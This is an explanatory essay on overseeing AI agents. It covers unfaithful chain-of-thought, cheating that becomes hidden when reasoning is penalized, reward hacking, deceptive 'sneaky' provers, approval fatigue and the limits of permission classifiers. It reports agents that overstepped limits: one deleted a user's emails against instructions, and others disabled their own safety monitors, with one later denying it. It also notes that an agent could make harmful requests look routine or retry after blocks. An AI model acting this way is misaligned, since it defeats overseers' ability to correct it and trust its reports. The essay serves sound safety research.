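An explanation can be true and convincing without describing what produced the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have several ways to test whether this reasoning is faithful.

One way to test a model's explanations is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) did this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only one time in four on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). If a coding agent behaved the same way, an overseer who read its reasoning would usually not learn that a sentence in a downloaded file had changed its plan.

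Another way is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer depends on it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted single steps and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. In three families of models, steps beyond the first 70–85% of the chain had little or even negative effect on the answer. Those late steps are poor evidence of how the model reached its answer, but they could still be useful to an overseer, because a calculation that confirms an answer is worth checking even if the model had already settled on it.

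*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison by Young of 12 open models, whose reasoning was faithful between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

The evidence conflicts on whether training makes reasoning more or less faithful. The same paper cites an experiment in which rewarding models only for answers that a program could check reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. But *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the study used only one type of hint. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) may explain some of the disagreement. It finds that training on checkable answers can make reasoning more informative about a model's behavior, but the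 effect depends strongly on the training data. The gains came mostly because models paid closer attention to the prompt, not because their answers depended more on their reasoning.

Tests of faithfulness sometimes give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares tests that work on the text a model reads with tests that make the model forget the knowledge behind a step. It finds that the two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric, so passing one test is not enough to call a model faithful.

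Developers can also reward a model for passing such tests. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, suggests changing the input factors that a model calls decisive in its reasoning, then checking whether its answer changes as that reasoning implies. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a server because nobody uses it. The developer edits the usage log to show a thousand visitors a day and asks again. If the agent still wants to delete the server, the reason it gave was probably not the real one. Nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds convincing, which removes the incentive in the table. However, the check covers only the factors the model mentions, so an agent could pass if it considered the log but also preferred deletion for a reason it left out.

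### Penalizing the reasoning

A developer who reads a model's plan to cheat in its reasoning may want to penalize the model for writing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

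During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheating solutions also grew by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

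An overseer who relied on the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. Even at the end, though, the overseer could have found nearly two thirds of the cheating by reading the reasoning.

Other companies have made the same mistake with models they released. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models graded the written reasoning. OpenAI found no clear decline in how much the reasoning revealed, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and changed the post to address Redwood's most important criticisms. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes a similar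 error in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. A small amount of such grading may do little harm, but OpenAI still expects that enough of it would make reasoning less informative, so its policy is to reward answers without grading the reasoning.

That policy removes one reason for a model to write misleading reasoning, but it does not make the reasoning faithful. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with deliberately wrong rewards based only on their outputs. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another asked the model to score two responses that people liked equally, and rewarded scores that favored Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude. A coding task rewarded programs that passed some of the tests but not all.

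The models learned to earn these rewards in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the right reward. Their reasoning mostly still described the task in the instructions. Some wrote about staying within the word limit and then produced an answer three times too long. Another language model, which read only the instructions and the reasoning, detected 18% of the violations.

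Nobody had penalized these models for admitting anything. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons mainly about its instructions, while training changes its outputs to suit the reward. If the reward is slightly wrong, a developer could therefore get explanations that look sincere but have little to do with the model's behavior. This is a serious problem for human approval because developers rarely have a perfect reward for complicated work.

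As a remedy, they show a language model outputs with high and low rewards and ask it to guess what the reward favors. They then add the guess to the instructions and continue training. The trained model starts to mention the real reward in its reasoning, with remarks such as "We need to produce buggy solution" in the coding task. This raised scores on two measures of how well a reader could detect the problem by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. The method does not correct a faulty reward, but it makes developers more likely to discover the fault.

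### Training solutions to be checkable

For an overseer checking a single action, knowing whether it is right matters more than knowing how the AI arrived at it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model directly to give explanations that help with this judgment, using school mathematics problems with known answers.

One experiment first rewarded a model only for correct answers. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were right. The reward favored true answers, but the explanations still got worse because the reward didn't depend on whether anyone could follow them.

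Their alternative has a prover and a much smaller verifier, both language models. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including solutions that provers wrote in earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that convince it.

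In the theory behind the method, a helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for an incorrect one, and more convincing correct solutions get higher rewards. This fixes the problem in the table at the start of the section by separating its rows. In practice, training worked better when any solution less convincing than average received a fixed penalty, even if it was correct.

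Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's, even though the original model was much worse at mathematics. This surprised the researchers, because they had not trained the prover on human judgments. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model rewarded for correctness alone, a loss they call a legibility tax.

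The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training with the method became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both failures. If the pattern is real, a highly capable AI judge may be a poor stand-in for a human overseer, because it accepts solutions that a person can't follow.

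The sneaky prover also improved. Its errors became subtler, and people got worse at finding them, although the evidence about people comes from a pilot study with admitted design flaws. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model given different instructions, so the training also taught the helpful prover to deceive. A developer who wanted to deploy the helpful prover would have good reason to train the two roles separately.

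Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness both hold exactly when their game has a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier moving first. The theorem assumes the prover could learn any strategy. It doesn't show that training will find the equilibrium, and the verifiers in the experiment were not fully sound. Separately trained attackers could still fool some of them after several rounds, though larger verifiers were harder to fool.

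One way to avoid the legibility tax is to separate the reasoning that finds an answer from the argument that defends it. The developer can then reward the argument for being easy to check without penalizing the reasoning, so the model can still reason in whatever way works best.

The self-proving models of Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues must satisfy a fixed algorithm instead of a trained verifier. Suppose a model outputs 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60, along with the equation 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. The algorithm confirms the arithmetic and checks that 12 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide 3 × 84 − 4 × 60, which is 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. A wrong answer has no such proof, so a model rewarded for satisfying this algorithm is rewarded only for correct answers.

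Developers can use such a reward only where an exact test exists, and Kirchner's method needs problems with known answers. The explanation "Nobody will miss this database" has neither an exact test nor a known answer. A developer could grade it by waiting to see whether anyone complains, but in most training runs a person, or a model of a person, would grade it by deciding whether it sounds right.

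## Experiments and field data on people approving agents' actions

An explanation can help only if the overseer reads it. Someone who approves a coding agent's commands may see dozens or hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, while trying to do other work.

### One dangerous command per session

In 2026 Anthropic tested how well people check such requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Phillippi, 2026), the company's own announcement, reports that it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

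Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. An automated classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout.

This decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it compares different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth, and they might have approved the command wherever it appeared.

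The results also show that these testers would have added little to the classifier. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognize too.

If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the formula for accumulated risk gives these chances of at least one harmful action in 1,000 proposals:

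| Reviewer | Share of harmful proposals caught | Chance of at least one harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 63% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 61% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 58% |
| Classifier | 89% | 10% |

At the measured rate, human review is only slightly better than no review. The classifier removes most of the risk over 1,000 proposals, but over 10,000 the risk with the classifier rises to 67%.

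People might do better on their own projects, because the testers had no data to lose and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas Grigorev approved an ordinary command that came with a plausible reason. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, which it was about to make the default. An independent study of people working on their own code would be more convincing, though its results would have to be very different to close the gap between 14% and 89%.

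### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Phillippi. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were harmful, an overseer who refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.9%.

People's efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (text commands to the operating system). By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed almost anything.

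Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands. A plan describes the whole approach before the work starts, so a person can compare it with what they wanted. Many of these rejections are probably about design rather than danger, so the figure doesn't show that people would catch a harmful plan.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval.

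This difference doesn't prove that automatic approval is safer, because users chose which mode to work in. Those changing live systems may have been more likely to choose to approve each command, and their mistakes would also have been more serious.

Flagging can also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which did serious harm. If the safety system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be harmful, compared with 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones. This could happen if the system also tended to flag sessions in which the classifier had blocked something. A fair comparison would assign users to a mode at random and count the harm in all their sessions.

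### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48% reported reading requests carefully, 34% skimming them and 21% approving them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another, who had three hours to deliver something, said they read none of the code and only tested it afterwards.

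These answers are hard to reconcile with the results of Anthropic's test. Practitioners may be more careful in their own work than paid testers, or they may overestimate how carefully they read.

They also ration their attention. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it works only when harmful requests look risky. An agent trying to get a harmful action approved would do best to make the request look routine.

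Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Some systems learn from a user's past decisions which requests to approve automatically. If the user had approved requests without reading them because they were tired or in a hurry, such a system would learn to approve similar requests.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. "No" might mean that the agent must not read a particular password file, or that it must not do anything that requires the password. In the economic models of a veto, a refusal settles the matter, but a coding agent usually looks for another way to finish the task.

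### Rules written in advance

People might make better decisions if they set rules before the work starts, when they aren't holding up an action by deciding. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

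One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Person decides every action | Model refers some actions | Person writes rules first |
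|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They blocked significantly fewer than the first group, but the difference from the second group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules themselves did little harm. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, "allow" rules permitted only 15, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

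The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which put off the decision until the assistant was waiting for an answer. Every attempt to access private information was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without affecting the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests for types of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

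The second group's results show that flagging unrequested actions for approval isn't enough to prevent them. The model flagged all seven, but the participants still approved almost half.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since an unrequested action is not necessarily harmful. A participant might have liked the idea of a lounge pass, especially when spending imaginary money. The session took about 11 minutes, too short to measure the fatigue of a working day. Participants in all three groups also reported similarly high levels of control, so their sense of control did not indicate how much they blocked.

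### Commands and their consequences

Even a careful reader may be unable to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt did not give enough information for a good decision. Some cases had both problems.

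The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because the shell treats that character as shorthand for the directory. Among the reports that said whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss or leaks. These reports show that a person could read every word of a command and still not realize it would do serious damage, but they can't show how often agents cause damage, since people mostly publish the bad cases.

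Sometimes the danger lies in a step before the one a person is asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

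They tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
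| The same information, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version would state that the attachment contains data from the full invoices and that sending it would give the auditor that data. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the results are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Stating the consequence also gave no advantage when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps.

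Half the requests in this study were harmful. If only one in 1,000 were harmful and the volunteers judged as they did with the best prompt, they would refuse nearly 190 harmless requests for each harmful one they stopped.

The consequence statement comes from a separate monitor, which records what the agent does and which files the agent used to make each new file, and ignores the agent's own account. This makes the statement much closer to hard evidence than to an unverifiable claim, but the overseer has to trust the monitor. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. A person who relied on its summaries would probably miss most of the other 13.

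The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With one small open model as the agent, blocking reduced runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 out of 120, and harmless tasks completed from 104 to 100.

YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, avoids most advance approvals by making file changes reversible. It holds the agent's changes in a temporary area, and the user decides at the end whether to keep them. Meanwhile, the agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo them. The user has to approve only sensitive access in advance, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, with fewer interruptions.

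This lets the user review once what the commands did instead of repeatedly guessing what a command will do. The user still has to read the results, and some actions affect more than local files. For example, YoloFS couldn't have held back Grigorev's destroy command, because that command deleted resources on Amazon's servers.

### Approval without the justification

Claude Code's automatic mode removes the person from most decisions. Reading files and editing them within the project need no approval. A classifier judges the remaining actions in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage reasons about the flagged actions.

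The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. Anthropic also found in tests that the classifier was worse at catching unauthorized actions when it saw the agent's messages and the results of its actions, so the agent's justifications seem to have done more harm than good, at least for this classifier.

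The drawback is that when an agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent found the job's name or made it up. The classifier also would not have seen the contents of Grigorev's state file, but it might still have blocked the destroy command, because he had asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they include no harmful actions that everyone missed. A miss rate of 17% would raise the 10% risk in the earlier table to 16%.

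In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A user who remembers what they meant has an advantage over the classifier here, if they read the agent's request for approval.

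When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This suits a helpful agent but gives a hostile one several tries. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 30% of the time within three attempts and 90% within twenty. The real figures should be lower because repeated attempts at the same action would probably fail for the same reason, though an agent that learned from each refusal could improve its chances.

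Anthropic still recommends that users carefully review changes to important infrastructure themselves, and it doesn't consider the classifier a replacement for that review. It defends automatic approval by comparing it with what people usually do. That comparison seems right for routine work, but it isn't a reason to stop reading the few requests that could destroy a company's data.

### Asking only at chosen points

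Some rules for agents now reserve human attention for certain actions and decisions. Singapore's governance framework asks organizations to require human approval at significant points, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It requires a person to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks.

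A classifier could choose which requests a person reviews. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 89% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. It would send about five requests in every 1,000 to a person, and nearly one in five of those would be harmful. This is much closer to the conditions in which Hossain's volunteers refused between 45% and 76% of harmful requests. The person would also have time to ask for evidence, such as a list of the resources a command will delete.

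However, the person would never see the harmful requests that the classifier allowed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the person would keep formal authority over every action, but the classifier would have real authority over nearly all of them.

### Who checks the checker

Somebody therefore has to find out how often the classifier is wrong. Reading a random sample of the actions it approved would be very inefficient, because at the rates above only about one in 9,000 would be harmful, and a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would miss six out of seven harmful actions.

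Planting dangerous commands is a better way to test the classifier, as it was for measuring people. If the classifier caught all of 3,000 planted commands, the tester could be 95% confident that it misses at most one in 1,000 commands of that kind. The result would not apply to kinds of danger the tester had not thought of, or to an agent that searched for the classifier's weaknesses.

Outside testers can help with this. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Phillippi reports that Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The improvement therefore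 extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. But Apollo worked with Anthropic for only two weeks, and users cannot easily repeat the work whenever the classifier changes.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the check. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Nothing outside the agent enforced her instruction. An email server that refused to delete anything without her confirmation would have protected the messages whether or not the agent understood her.

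An agent may also interfere with an existing check. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during routine coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The agents seem to have treated ordinary instructions as permission. One of them later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

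OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet, and it had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring. The answer matters for training the next model, but in either case the monitoring had depended on the agents not interfering with it. OpenAI also found several other cases in which agents had started software with monitoring switched off. An overseer who judged such agents by the number of alerts would have thought they were behaving well.
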